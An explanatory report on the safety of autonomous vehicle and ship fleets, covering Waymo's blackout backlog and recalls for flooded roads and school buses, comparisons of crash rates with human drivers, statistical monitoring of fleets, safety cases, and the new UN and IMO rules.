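A cluster of similar errors is strong evidence of a shared fault. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction, according to NHTSA. If such errors were independent and averaged one a month there (an invented rate), the chance of seven in one day would be about 1 in 100 trillion.

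### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city (Fortune, 2025). Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote operator that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but their requests created a backlog.

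Waymo (2026) reported in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours, though at about 3 p.m. Waymo began returning cars to depots because of power cuts at its own facilities. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at intersections. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended rides and stepped up its efforts to park cars or send them back to depots.

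Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the category for cars that can't proceed without help, though some had other causes, such as congestion. More than 96 per cent of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. A spokesperson said that Waymo's roadside crews or tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars and emergency workers had moved two, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

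*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the consequences. The city identified 42 reported incidents involving autonomous vehicles, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. A stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The city also recorded at least four incidents in which first responders moved cars, twice as many as Waymo knew of. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended rides, which prevents new trips but doesn't move cars that are already stuck.

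KQED reported that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide. A simple calculation shows how quickly such a team can fall behind. All its numbers are invented, except for the 829 cars. Suppose the operators can answer 40 requests a minute from San Francisco:

- If each car asks for help every 25 minutes, the operators receive 33 requests a minute and can keep up.
- If each car asks after every 10 minutes of driving, the fleet would need 83 answers a minute. The operators can still give only 40, so each car gets an answer about every 21 minutes and spends 11 of those minutes waiting. At any moment, about 430 cars are standing still.

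Each car in this calculation does what its designers intended, and a simulation of one car at one dark signal would show no fault. To find the problem in advance, a developer has to simulate the whole fleet and its operators together.

The outage knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic signals, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The loss of cellular service may also have affected the cars, though Waymo attributes the delays to the surge in requests. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, observed that some robotaxis were blocking others. To clear such a jam, operators may have to move particular cars first, which is difficult if they and the software treat each car separately.

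Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that its cars send fewer requests. Both measures make sense for another blackout, but an earthquake could produce a surge of different requests. The city wants emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and California's Senate Bill 1246 will require companies to notify local authorities when a whole fleet fails.

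### The flooded-road recall

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The water swept it into a creek. Waymo's safety board decided on a recall four days later. The report covers 3,791 vehicles with Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems and lists all of them as having the defect.

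Both generations therefore had the same fault. The car had detected the water, so the problem was apparently in its decision-making rather than its perception.

Waymo applied an interim remedy to all the vehicles on the day of the incident. It used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when the risk of flooding was high. The remedy was quick to apply, but it didn't make the cars stop at deep water, and Waymo was still developing the final remedy.

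On 20 May, another empty Waymo car drove into a flooded road and got stuck, this time in Atlanta. Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reported that Waymo then halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston. San Antonio had been without service since late April. According to The Next Web, the Atlanta flooding began before the National Weather Service issued a flash-flood warning. A restriction that depends on such a warning fails for every car in the city if the warning is late.

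A passenger in Atlanta told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that her Waymo had got stuck in water three times. It first pulled over for safety into a flooded car park, and a remote agent had to reverse it out. About 15 minutes later it drove into a flooded road at normal speed, and then got stuck again under a bridge. This is one person's account, but it describes a car whose fallback of pulling over took it into water it should have avoided.

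A uniform fleet can also be too cautious everywhere. In early May, a Waymo in Austin blocked traffic at water that drivers in the next lane crossed easily, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*. A fix that made every car stop at any water would prevent drownings, but it could block hundreds of streets during a storm, so the developer has to test the fix on shallow water as well as deep.

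### Uniformity or deliberate diversity

When every vehicle in a fleet runs the same policy, each mile driven by any of them provides evidence about the same software, and one correction repairs the whole fleet. Other road users and emergency crews also have only one style of driving to learn. But the whole fleet shares each fault. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported that Waymo issued two more recalls on the same day in November 2026, each covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently its entire fleet, and again both generations.

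An operator could reduce this risk by running two different policies. Suppose a shared fault stops all the vehicles with a given policy on 1 day in 1,000, and that the two policies fail independently:

| Fleet of 1,000 vehicles | Chance on a given day that at least 500 stop | Chance on a given day that all 1,000 stop |
|---|---|---|
| One policy | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two policies, 500 vehicles each | About 1 in 500 | 1 in 1 million |

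Whether the second policy helps depends on how many stopped vehicles the city can handle. If 500 are enough to bring traffic to a halt, using two policies doubles the number of bad days. If the city can handle 500 but not 1,000, using two policies nearly eliminates bad days.

The second policy also has to fail independently of the first, which is hard to achieve. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of the same program. In a million tests, the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. Two networks trained on the same recordings could also fail in the same rare situations. With the fleet split evenly between them, each would accumulate evidence only half as fast.

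Most fleet operators therefore seem better off running one policy and diversifying what the vehicles depend on. During the blackout, a second policy would have helped little if its cars had relied on the same remote operators. Separate teams with separate communications would have helped more, and so would a fallback that clears the intersection without waiting for a remote answer. A simple monitor with different sensors and code can also protect vehicles from faults in the policy without doubling the work of approving it.

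Sister ships may share satellite positioning, electronic charts and a control centre on shore. Interference with satellite signals can mislead every ship in a strait at once, so each ship should also be able to fix its position by radar and measured depth. If the control centre loses power, ten ships may need help at the same time. An operator can rehearse such a failure before any of them sails without a crew.

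### Fleets from different makers

Tesla and Waymo have both carried passengers in Austin and Dallas, so their cars can already meet there. Recall reports cover one manufacturer at a time, which makes it hard to judge how well the cars handle each other. After the blackout, the California regulator asked whether other companies' cars had also stalled, but Waymo didn't answer this in its reply.

Two policies can conflict even if each works well when every vehicle runs the same one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two ships approach on opposite courses at 8 metres per second each. They are 5,000 metres apart along their courses and due to pass starboard to starboard, 700 metres apart. Maker A's policy treats 500 metres as safe, so its ship holds its course. Maker B's policy requires 1,000 metres, so its ship treats the encounter as head-on and turns 20 degrees to starboard, a manoeuvre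 that assumes the other ship will do the same.

| Ships that meet | Closest approach |
|---|---|
| Two from maker A | 700 m |
| Two from maker B | About 1,050 m |
| One from each | About 180 m |

In the mixed encounter, B turns across A's bow and comes much closer to A than if neither ship had turned. A's policy might respond to B's turn, but testing each policy only against copies of itself would never show how.

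Identical policies can also conflict. If two cars with the same policy reach a four-way stop together, each might wait two seconds, start, see the other moving and stop again. A small random delay would break the deadlock.

An assessor therefore has to test every pairing, including each policy with itself, which makes 15 for five makers. Competitors are unlikely to give each other their software, but a regulator, an independent laboratory or, for ships, a classification society could run all the policies in one simulator without revealing how they work.

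## Monitoring the fleet in service and checking that fixes work

Once a policy is in service, the operator has to measure how the vehicles behave. The operator can then compare the fleet with human drivers or crews, and can find a new fault before it causes serious harm.

### What to count

Operators count crashes and more frequent events that may warn of a crash. Each count needs a denominator, which can be the distance driven or the number of encounters in which the event could have happened.

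| Measure | Relevant encounters | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes, by severity | Junctions crossed, pedestrians passed | Too rare to judge one software version quickly |
| Near misses, such as passing within a metre of a cyclist | Cyclists overtaken, ships crossed | Someone has to choose the limit |
| Rule violations | Red lights, stopped school buses, ships with right of way | A vehicle that misread the scene may not record its own violation |
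| Interventions by a safety filter, remote staff or a person on board | Situations of the type that needed help | A new threshold for asking changes the count |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car wrongly passes 1 in 100 stopped school buses and meets one such bus every 1,000 miles in term time. It then commits 10 violations per million miles. In the summer holidays the rate per mile falls to zero, although the policy and its rate of violations per bus have not changed.

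The count and the denominator also have to cover the same vehicles and places. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides incidents involving autonomous vehicles by miles driven in California. Some of the incidents happened outside California, so the rate is too high by an unknown amount. The raw count rose slightly over time and the rate per mile fell slightly, but neither trend was distinguishable from chance.

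### Crash rates against human drivers

A comparison with human drivers must cover the same kind of crash, on the same kind of road, counted in the same way. Waymo illustrates the counting problem with 2022 figures from American police, who recorded 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because many crashes involve more than one vehicle. An operator counts each of its own cars that crashes, so the matching human figure is 3.3. If the operator used 1.9 instead, a fleet that crashed as often as human drivers would appear to crash 70 per cent more often.

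Reporting also differs, because companies have to report even minor crashes to the federal regulator, while people often don't call the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from a research institute funded by American car insurers, estimates that around half of all crashes and a third of those with injuries go unreported.

The largest comparison is Waymo's own, which it updates on its website. Waymo uses police records from the same counties, leaves out freeways, gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes. IIHS instead used the federal crash reports, keeping only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. A third study, by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo, used insurance claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under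 Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises its results.

| Study | Driverless miles | Human benchmark | Difference for Waymo's cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Police-reported crashes in the same areas | 82% fewer crashes with any injury, 95% fewer with serious injury or death |
| IIHS | About 50 million, 2021–2024 | 222 billion miles in the same places and years | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes, 81% fewer with injuries |
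| Swiss Re with Waymo | 25.3 million | Claims against all drivers | 88% fewer claims for property damage, 92% fewer for injury |
| Swiss Re with Waymo | 25.3 million | Claims against drivers of recent models | 86% fewer for property damage, 90% fewer for injury |

Waymo's figures correspond to about 182 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,023, a difference far too large to be chance. The IIHS result rests on 64 crashes, so chance alone means the reduction could be anywhere from roughly 59 to 75 per cent. The result also varied by city, from 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco and 4 per cent more in Austin, where the cars had driven little.

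The reduction is smallest for rear-end crashes. Waymo's cars had 88 rear-end crashes with injuries, against 169 expected, while conflicts at junctions led to only 15 injury crashes, against 404 expected. Rear-end crashes make up almost half of the remaining injury crashes. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, studied federal reports from all operators and found that in serious rear-end crashes the driverless car is usually in front. It struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle struck it, while for human-driven vehicles the two numbers are equal. This is a good reason to count forced braking throughout service as well as during a rollout.

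### Objections to company-run comparisons

*We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) collected objections from several researchers. *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* (The Argument, 2026) answered them in detail. Its author disclosed having a wife who works at Google, Waymo's sister company.

Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that he had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis and did not have the raw data. The Argument replied that anyone can download Waymo's crash list and mileage, but it also quoted a journalist who checks those reports and said the results would be more credible from someone else. IIHS has since published an independent analysis, which largely answers Liu's objection for the years to 2024. That analysis still depends on mileage figures that Waymo publishes voluntarily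 and other operators don't publish, and on crash descriptions written by the operators. Those descriptions can mislead: when Jang had a language model read them for 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, the model recognised this in only 7.

Robotaxis often drive with no one inside to injure. Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, noted that Waymo's cars carry no passengers for about half of their mileage in California. Jang measured the effect in 167 driverless crashes. Someone was hurt in 14 per cent of the crashes with an empty car and 44 per cent of those with an occupied one, compared with 66 per cent for human-driven vehicles. Empty cars accounted for about 42 per cent of the gap in severity between driverless and human-driven crashes. Waymo replies that airbags inflate whether or not anyone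 is on board, and that crashes with an inflated airbag are also down by 82 per cent. This is convincing evidence that empty cars can't explain most of the reduction in injury crashes per mile.

Missy Cummings of George Mason University objected that no one outside Waymo knows how much remote staff contribute to the record. Waymo pointed to an audit by TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company, which found that its remote assistance follows good industry practice. The audit gives no figure for how often a remote answer prevented a crash. The published rate is still valid for the cars and their remote staff together, but it might not hold if each staff member had to serve many more cars.

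Waymo's cars have been in too few fatal crashes to show whether they cause fewer deaths than human drivers. By September 2025, they had been in two in 127 million miles, including one in which a speeding driver hit a queue where a Waymo car was waiting at a traffic light. Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, compared this with the national figure of one death per 80 million miles and concluded that Waymo's rate was higher. The Argument objected that he had compared vehicles involved with people killed. By its calculation, a human-driven vehicle is involved in a fatal crash once every 56 million miles, slightly more often than Waymo's cars. At the national rate, 127 million miles would lead to an average of 1.6 deaths, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would still have about a 20 per cent chance of having none. Waymo accepts that it can't yet draw conclusions about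 deaths alone, and Koopman estimates that it will need around 2 billion miles to do so.

The hardest objection to answer is that the published crash rates combine every software version. Koopman suggests companies "reset the odometer" after a major update. Waymo replies that splitting up the miles makes the results less certain, and that it reviews each release before deployment. Both are right. In October 2025 Waymo's fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week (NHTSA, 2025). At the published rate, it would have about nine injury crashes in seven weeks. A bad release might raise that to 13, but an increase that size could easily happen by chance.

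There is therefore strong evidence that Waymo's fleet has injured fewer people per mile than the average driver on the same streets. This evidence does not apply to other companies and is of little use for judging the latest release. For that, an operator needs to track events that happen more often than injuries and use a method that detects small changes.

### Detecting a rising rate

A cumulative-sum chart, which the British statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small excesses over time. If x is the number of events this week and C the running score, then

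C(this week) = max(0, C(last week) + x − k)

The operator investigates when C reaches a limit h. The allowance k lies between the normal weekly count, μ₀, and the count that the operator wants to detect, μ₁:

k = (μ₁ − μ₀)/ln(μ₁/μ₀)

In this invented example, a fleet normally cuts in too close to a cyclist 4 times a week, and the operator wants to detect a rise to 8. Then k = 4/ln 2 ≈ 5.8, which rounds to 6, and the operator sets h at 8. An update at the start of week 6 doubles the rate.

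| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events | 3 | 5 | 7 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 7 | 10 | 9 |
| Score C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 10 |

The score passes the limit in week 9, the fourth week after the update. The 7 events in week 3 raise it only briefly, because the next week is quiet. If events occur independently, this chart detects a doubled rate after 4.6 weeks on average and gives a false alarm about once in 33 years. A simpler rule of investigating any week with 12 or more events would take about nine weeks to detect the same change and give a false alarm once in 21 years.

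The sequential test for a staged rollout ends with a decision to stop or proceed, but the chart returns to zero and continues, so it can also catch a fault that appears months later, for example with the first snow. If the fleet drives twice as far in a week, the operator has to double the allowance for that week, or the extra driving alone will set off an alarm. An operator with 50 such charts should expect a false alarm about every eight months.

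### The school-bus recall

Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. Waymo had also designed its cars not to hold up "priority vehicles", which include school buses. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that these two aims conflicted after a software release dated 20 August 2025.

The release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. An existing feature, which moves the car out of the way of priority vehicles, had not caused the problem before. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to clear the way while the bus's lights were still flashing or its arm was still out. A test of the prediction component alone might have shown an improvement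 and missed the fault, which appeared only when the unchanged priority-vehicle feature used the new predictions.

Waymo installed the release on most of its fleet in mid-September, and the rest of the case unfolded over the next three months:

- **22 September:** A car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and drove on too early. Waymo's monitoring recorded it, and Waymo later identified it as the first known case.
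- **October:** Engineers investigated a rise in the rate at which cars passed stopped buses, found the cause and wrote a correction. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after a car in Atlanta drove around a bus near children who were getting off.
- **30 October:** A company safety committee decided to release the correction as a hotfix, outside the normal schedule.
- **5 to 17 November:** Waymo installed the hotfix on all affected vehicles in stages.
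- **2 December:** Its safety board decided on a recall, which it filed on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles.

The monitoring worked in that a rising rate led engineers to the cause within weeks. No collision resulted from the fault, so a system that tracked only crashes would have missed it. But about nine weeks passed between the wide release and the last hotfix. In a letter to Waymo, Austin's school district reported a rate of 1.5 illegal passes a week there and asked the company to stop driving while children were getting on and off buses (Austin ISD, 2025). Waymo refused, the district told CBS News (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025).

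The company and the school districts counted different things:

| Who counted | What they counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Citations (traffic tickets) it linked to this fault, 25 September to 14 November 2025 | 12 |
| Austin school district | Illegal passes of its buses since the start of the school year | 19 by 20 November, 20 by 1 December, 23 by late January |
| Atlanta schools | Illegal passes since May 2025 | 9 by late January |

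A pass can happen without a citation, as on 22 September, and its cause can differ from the recalled fault. Atlanta's count, which Education Week (2026) reported along with Austin's 23, starts three months before the faulty release. Neither count can therefore replace the other.

### Whether the fix worked

The Austin district complained that five passes had happened after Waymo assured it on 5 November that the software was in place. Waymo didn't finish installing the hotfix until 17 November, so some of those cars may have had the old version. The old version can't explain the pass on 1 December. The bus had been standing with its lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* (2025).

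A pass on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigators, describes an empty Waymo car that stopped correctly for a bus in Austin. The car then sent remote staff a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The hotfix could have completely removed the original fault without preventing this pass. After a fix, an operator should therefore keep counting every illegal pass and then sort the cases by cause.

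On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy was adequate. It had found that most reported incidents came after 17 November 2025, when Waymo completed the fix. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NHTSA has not found that the remedy failed or established what caused the later incidents, and its notice gives no incident total.

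Finding that most of the passes came after the fix doesn't prove that the rate stayed the same, because the period after the fix was much longer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cars passed 20 buses in the nine weeks before the fix and 35 in the 35 weeks of term after it. Most of the passes would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen by more than half. Cars would still have passed one bus a week, though, and a fix for a fault like this should reduce the rate further.

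Waymo said that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car is cited only if a camera or an officer records it passing a school bus and someone acts on the record. Counts of how many school buses the cars met and how many they passed would be better evidence.

The same figures could test a claim by Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, that the November updates had made the cars better than human drivers in this situation (KSAT, *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025). Human drivers committed most of the thousands of violations that Austin's buses recorded in the school year, according to School Bus Fleet (2026), and five other vehicles passed the same bus on 12 January. But human drivers also meet far more buses, so a fair comparison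 would use violations per encounter. The district could calculate this rate for both groups from its cameras if it counted the vehicles that stopped as well as those that didn't.

Suppose, for illustration, that after a fix a car still passes 1 in 1,000 stopped buses. By the 3/N rule, the operator needs about 3,000 encounters without a pass to rule out a fault that frequent with 95 per cent confidence. If the fleet meets 100 stopped buses on each school day, this takes 30 school days, so a fix completed in mid-November could not pass the test before January. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100 would take only 300 encounters without a pass, or three school days, so an operator can confirm an improvement long before it can call the fault fixed. The encounters also have to resemble those in which the fault appeared, so they count only if the car waits long enough to seem in the way.

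### What ships record

Large ships carry a voyage data recorder, the counterpart of an aircraft's black box. It stores the ship's position, speed and heading, the radar picture, bridge and radio conversations, and rudder and engine orders. Recorders under the current IMO standard keep at least 30 days of data, with the last 48 hours also stored in capsules built to survive a sinking. This is enough to reconstruct how a crew handled an encounter. For a learned policy, the operator should also store the software version, the objects the policy detected, each command it gave, every correction by the safety filter, and all messages to and from shore. Without these extra records, an investigator may be able to tell that the ship turned late, but not whether the policy failed to detect the other vessel or detected it but delayed the turn.

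Under IMO guidelines, a ship's recording belongs to the shipowner, who has to make it available to accident investigators. Outside researchers can study only the tracks that ships broadcast. These show how closely two ships passed and when each one turned, which is enough to count near misses without the owner's help. But the tracks leave out many small boats and don't show what the policy detected.

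A small fleet of ships produces too few serious events for a chart of counts to be useful. Take the earlier example of ten ships with five relevant encounters a day each, and suppose 1 in 10,000 becomes dangerous (these numbers are invented). The fleet would have about two dangerous encounters a year. If an update doubled that rate, an operator who investigated only after five dangerous encounters in a year would have just a 30 per cent chance of noticing within that year.

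Measurements taken at every encounter are far more sensitive. Suppose the ships normally pass others at an average distance of 1,500 metres, with a standard deviation of 400 metres. The average of 100 encounters, or two days of sailing, then has a standard error of 40 metres, so a fall of 120 metres would stand out. The operator could chart passing distance this way, along with when each turn began. The operator should also examine the closest passes one by one, because a few of them barely affect the average.

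Each company keeps much of what it learns from these measurements to itself. Governments investigate the most serious accidents at sea and publish reports, but shipping companies mostly handle near misses internally. If two owners ran the same policy and each saw one strange turn a year, neither would recognise a pattern. The software supplier could recognise it if its contracts gave it both owners' recordings.

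## Assembling the evidence for approval

A proof, a test result, a runtime monitor and a year of field data each support a different statement about a vehicle. A safety case joins them into a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use. The developer divides a broad claim into narrower ones until a single piece of evidence can support each, and records what each step assumes.

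MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) divides a vehicle's life into development, manufacturing, operation and decommissioning. The safety argument has to hold in all four. A car that was safe when it left the factory may not be safe after a workshop has replaced its windscreen and moved the camera.

### One claim and the evidence for it

Take the claim that an autonomous car keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead throughout its operational design domain (ODD), which here means city streets and main roads, by day and night, dry or wet. All the numbers in this example are invented. The developer has calculated a minimum gap and built four pieces of evidence around it:

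| Evidence | Result | Assumption | Where the argument could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | The network's commands always preserve the minimum gap | The car can brake at 5 m/s², and perception overestimates the gap by at most 3 m | Worn brakes or a slippery road |
| Test | No overestimate above 3 m in 3,000 recorded scenes | The scenes are independent and resemble the ODD | Only 60 of them show rain at night |
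| Runtime monitor | A radar check caught 380 of 400 planted overestimates and slowed the car | Real errors resemble the planted ones | Heavy spray affects camera and radar together |
| Field data | The gap was too short once per 100,000 km | The logged gap is correct | The log uses the same perception, so an overestimate hides the violation |

The test doesn't support the word "throughout" in the claim. By the 3/N rule, 3,000 scenes without a large overestimate give 95 per cent confidence that such errors occur in fewer than 0.1 per cent of scenes like these. The 60 scenes with rain at night only show that the rate in those conditions is below about 5 per cent. The developer can record more such scenes or remove rain at night from the ODD.

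The pieces also depend on one another. Suppose the fleet follows other vehicles a million times a day and perception overestimates the gap in 0.1 per cent of these encounters, or 1,000 a day. If the monitor misses 1 in 20 of these errors, 50 a day go undetected. If the car ahead brakes hard in 1 of 10,000 encounters, an undetected error coincides with hard braking about once in 200 days. But if spray causes many of the errors and the monitor misses half of the 1,000, this happens about once in 20 days. Drivers may also brake hard more often in the same weather, which would make it even more frequent.

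Some safety engineers record such doubts in the safety case as "defeaters" and accept a claim only after answering each of them. To answer them here, the developer could fit a few cars with separate instruments to check the logged gaps, and measure every car's braking at each service.

A software update makes only some of this evidence out of date. If the perception network changes, the results from the 3,000 scenes and the 400 planted errors no longer apply, but the proof still holds because it concerns the planning network. If the planning network changes, it needs a new proof. The perception results mostly still apply, although a car that now brakes later will see other vehicles from closer up. Each item of evidence should therefore be labelled with the software version and vehicle model it came from.

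A ship's safety case could contain the same branch, with passing distance in place of following distance. Because proofs and field data cover less at sea, the argument would have to rely more on simulated encounters.

### The two UN instruments on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, approved Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. Both apply to an automated driving system (ADS) that performs the whole driving task within its ODD, including systems that may ask a person to take over. The ADS must be free of unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026), in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, and Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), both written by lawyers,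 describe four main duties of the manufacturer:

- **Safety management system.** The manufacturer must run an audited system for managing safety from development to the end of the vehicle's life. The duty extends to suppliers.
- **Safety case.** The manufacturer must document its claims, arguments and evidence, and an authority or assessor reviews them.
- **Testing.** The evidence must come from simulation, test tracks and real roads. Authorities also audit the choice of scenarios to see whether it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions.
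- **In-service monitoring and reporting.** The vehicle must store safety data. The manufacturer must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year. Reportable events include collisions, emergency manoeuvres and driving outside the ODD.

Simulators must also meet credibility criteria, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. These duties belong together, as the safety-distance example shows, because the safety case contains assumptions about brakes and weather, and in-service data can reveal which are wrong.

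The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the texts rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, reproduces the minutes in *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). A manufacturer therefore has to justify most of its own thresholds, such as how hard it assumes other cars can brake, and the assessor has to decide whether to accept them.

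The technical content of the two instruments is largely the same, but their legal effect differs:

| | UN Regulation 185 | Global Technical Regulation 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Main users | The EU, Japan, South Korea and others that approve vehicles before sale | The United States, China, Canada and others |
| Effect | Binding on countries that apply it, which also recognise each other's approvals | A template that each country must turn into its own law |
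| Who judges the safety case | A type-approval authority | Whoever the country's own rules designate |

Regulation 185 can enter into force around 30 January 2027 at the earliest. It was still a draft on 30 July, according to a treaty notice (United Nations, 2026). It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months, and will enter into force on the day of adoption. UN News expected the new rules to enter into force about a month after the June vote, which is too early for Regulation 185.

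### Updates and learning under the new rules

Both instruments require manufacturers to have a process for software updates, and UN Regulation 156 already governs how they manage and document these. Sandhu and colleagues add that the framework assumes the software doesn't learn in the vehicle in ways that change how it drives. Under that assumption, assessors avoid the hardest case, a different policy in each car, but still face the more common one, in which a manufacturer retrains a network centrally and sends it to the fleet.

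In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed that authorities audit how a company manages its data, training, verification and change control, so that they would not have to re-approve each retrained version of a model, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A company could then correct a dangerous fault without waiting for an authority. But a well-run process can still produce a network with new faults, and the ContinualDrive benchmark showed that open-loop scores can hide them. If authorities stop reviewing individual updates, they should at least require closed-loop comparisons with the version in service and be able to inspect the results.

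Work on the gaps began before Regulation 185 had taken effect. At a meeting in Sydney in October, as GlobalAutoRegs summarises the documents, delegations raised these problems:

- The European Commission proposed an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet.
- The United Kingdom suggested considering requirements for how an ADS behaves when the remote support it expects does not arrive, which is what happened in the San Francisco blackout.
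- Japan pointed out that systems trained end to end make it hard to see why a car acted as it did, to reproduce the behaviour and to find the cause of an accident.
- The United Kingdom listed requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching assessment, and a definition of "critical occurrence" that contradicts itself.

The Commission also tested warning measures on recordings of ordinary American drivers, including 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Following distance separated crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883, compared with 0.832 for the time left before a collision at current speeds (0.5 is guessing). This is a good reason to ask operators for data on following distance, as in the branch above. However, autonomous cars fail in different ways from people, so the same measure may predict their crashes less well.

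According to GlobalAutoRegs, a guidance document dated 13 November 2026 covers the structure of the safety case and the evidence for it. The document is meant to help authorities in different countries apply the rules the same way.

### China, Britain and the United States

A Chinese delegate said in January that China's national standard would build on the draft global regulation and add more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). China published the standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July. GlobalAutoRegs lists it as mandatory for new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and for all types a year later.

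In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a Statement of Safety Principles that defines how safe a self-driving vehicle has to be. The government's draft sets the standard at "equivalent to a careful and competent human driver". Its ten principles describe observable driving behaviour and set no numerical targets. techUK, a trade association for technology companies, supports these choices in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* but asks for more guidance on applying them. The government still has to analyse the consultation responses, and Parliament must approve the final version before it takes effect.

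The British standard is higher than the average driver's, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Comparing a robotaxi fleet's crash statistics with those of all drivers therefore doesn't show that the fleet meets the standard. Tests against a model of an attentive driver are better evidence. But without numerical targets, two assessors could watch the same car follow a lorry and disagree about whether a careful driver would have left more room.

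The United States had no federal safety rule for ADS in force in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting the existing federal standards, which mostly concern equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. They don't need a federal agency to accept a safety case before a driverless car goes into service, though states may require permits. NHTSA can investigate and seek a recall once a problem appears, as it did over the behaviour of Waymo's vehicles around school buses.

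NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), which sought views on the draft global regulation in January, explains that the 1998 Agreement expects the United States to begin bringing some or all of the regulation into American law, or to explain in writing why it can't. So far NHTSA has chosen voluntary guidance. On 31 July 2026 it invited comments on possible chapters about safety cases, remote assistance and monitoring after deployment, with a deadline of 31 July 2027. In the meantime, companies must report certain crashes, and NHTSA has applied to continue this requirement in a streamlined form for three years. American regulators therefore have more power to find out what went wrong in a crash than to see a company's safety case beforehand.

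### Ships under the MASS Code

The IMO adopted its safety code for autonomous ships, the MASS Code, in May 2026, and countries have been able to apply it voluntarily since 1 July. It covers cargo ships under the SOLAS Convention, the main treaty on safety at sea, and those ships must still comply with SOLAS. According to the IMO, a remotely controlled or autonomous ship must be as safe, secure and clean as a conventional one.

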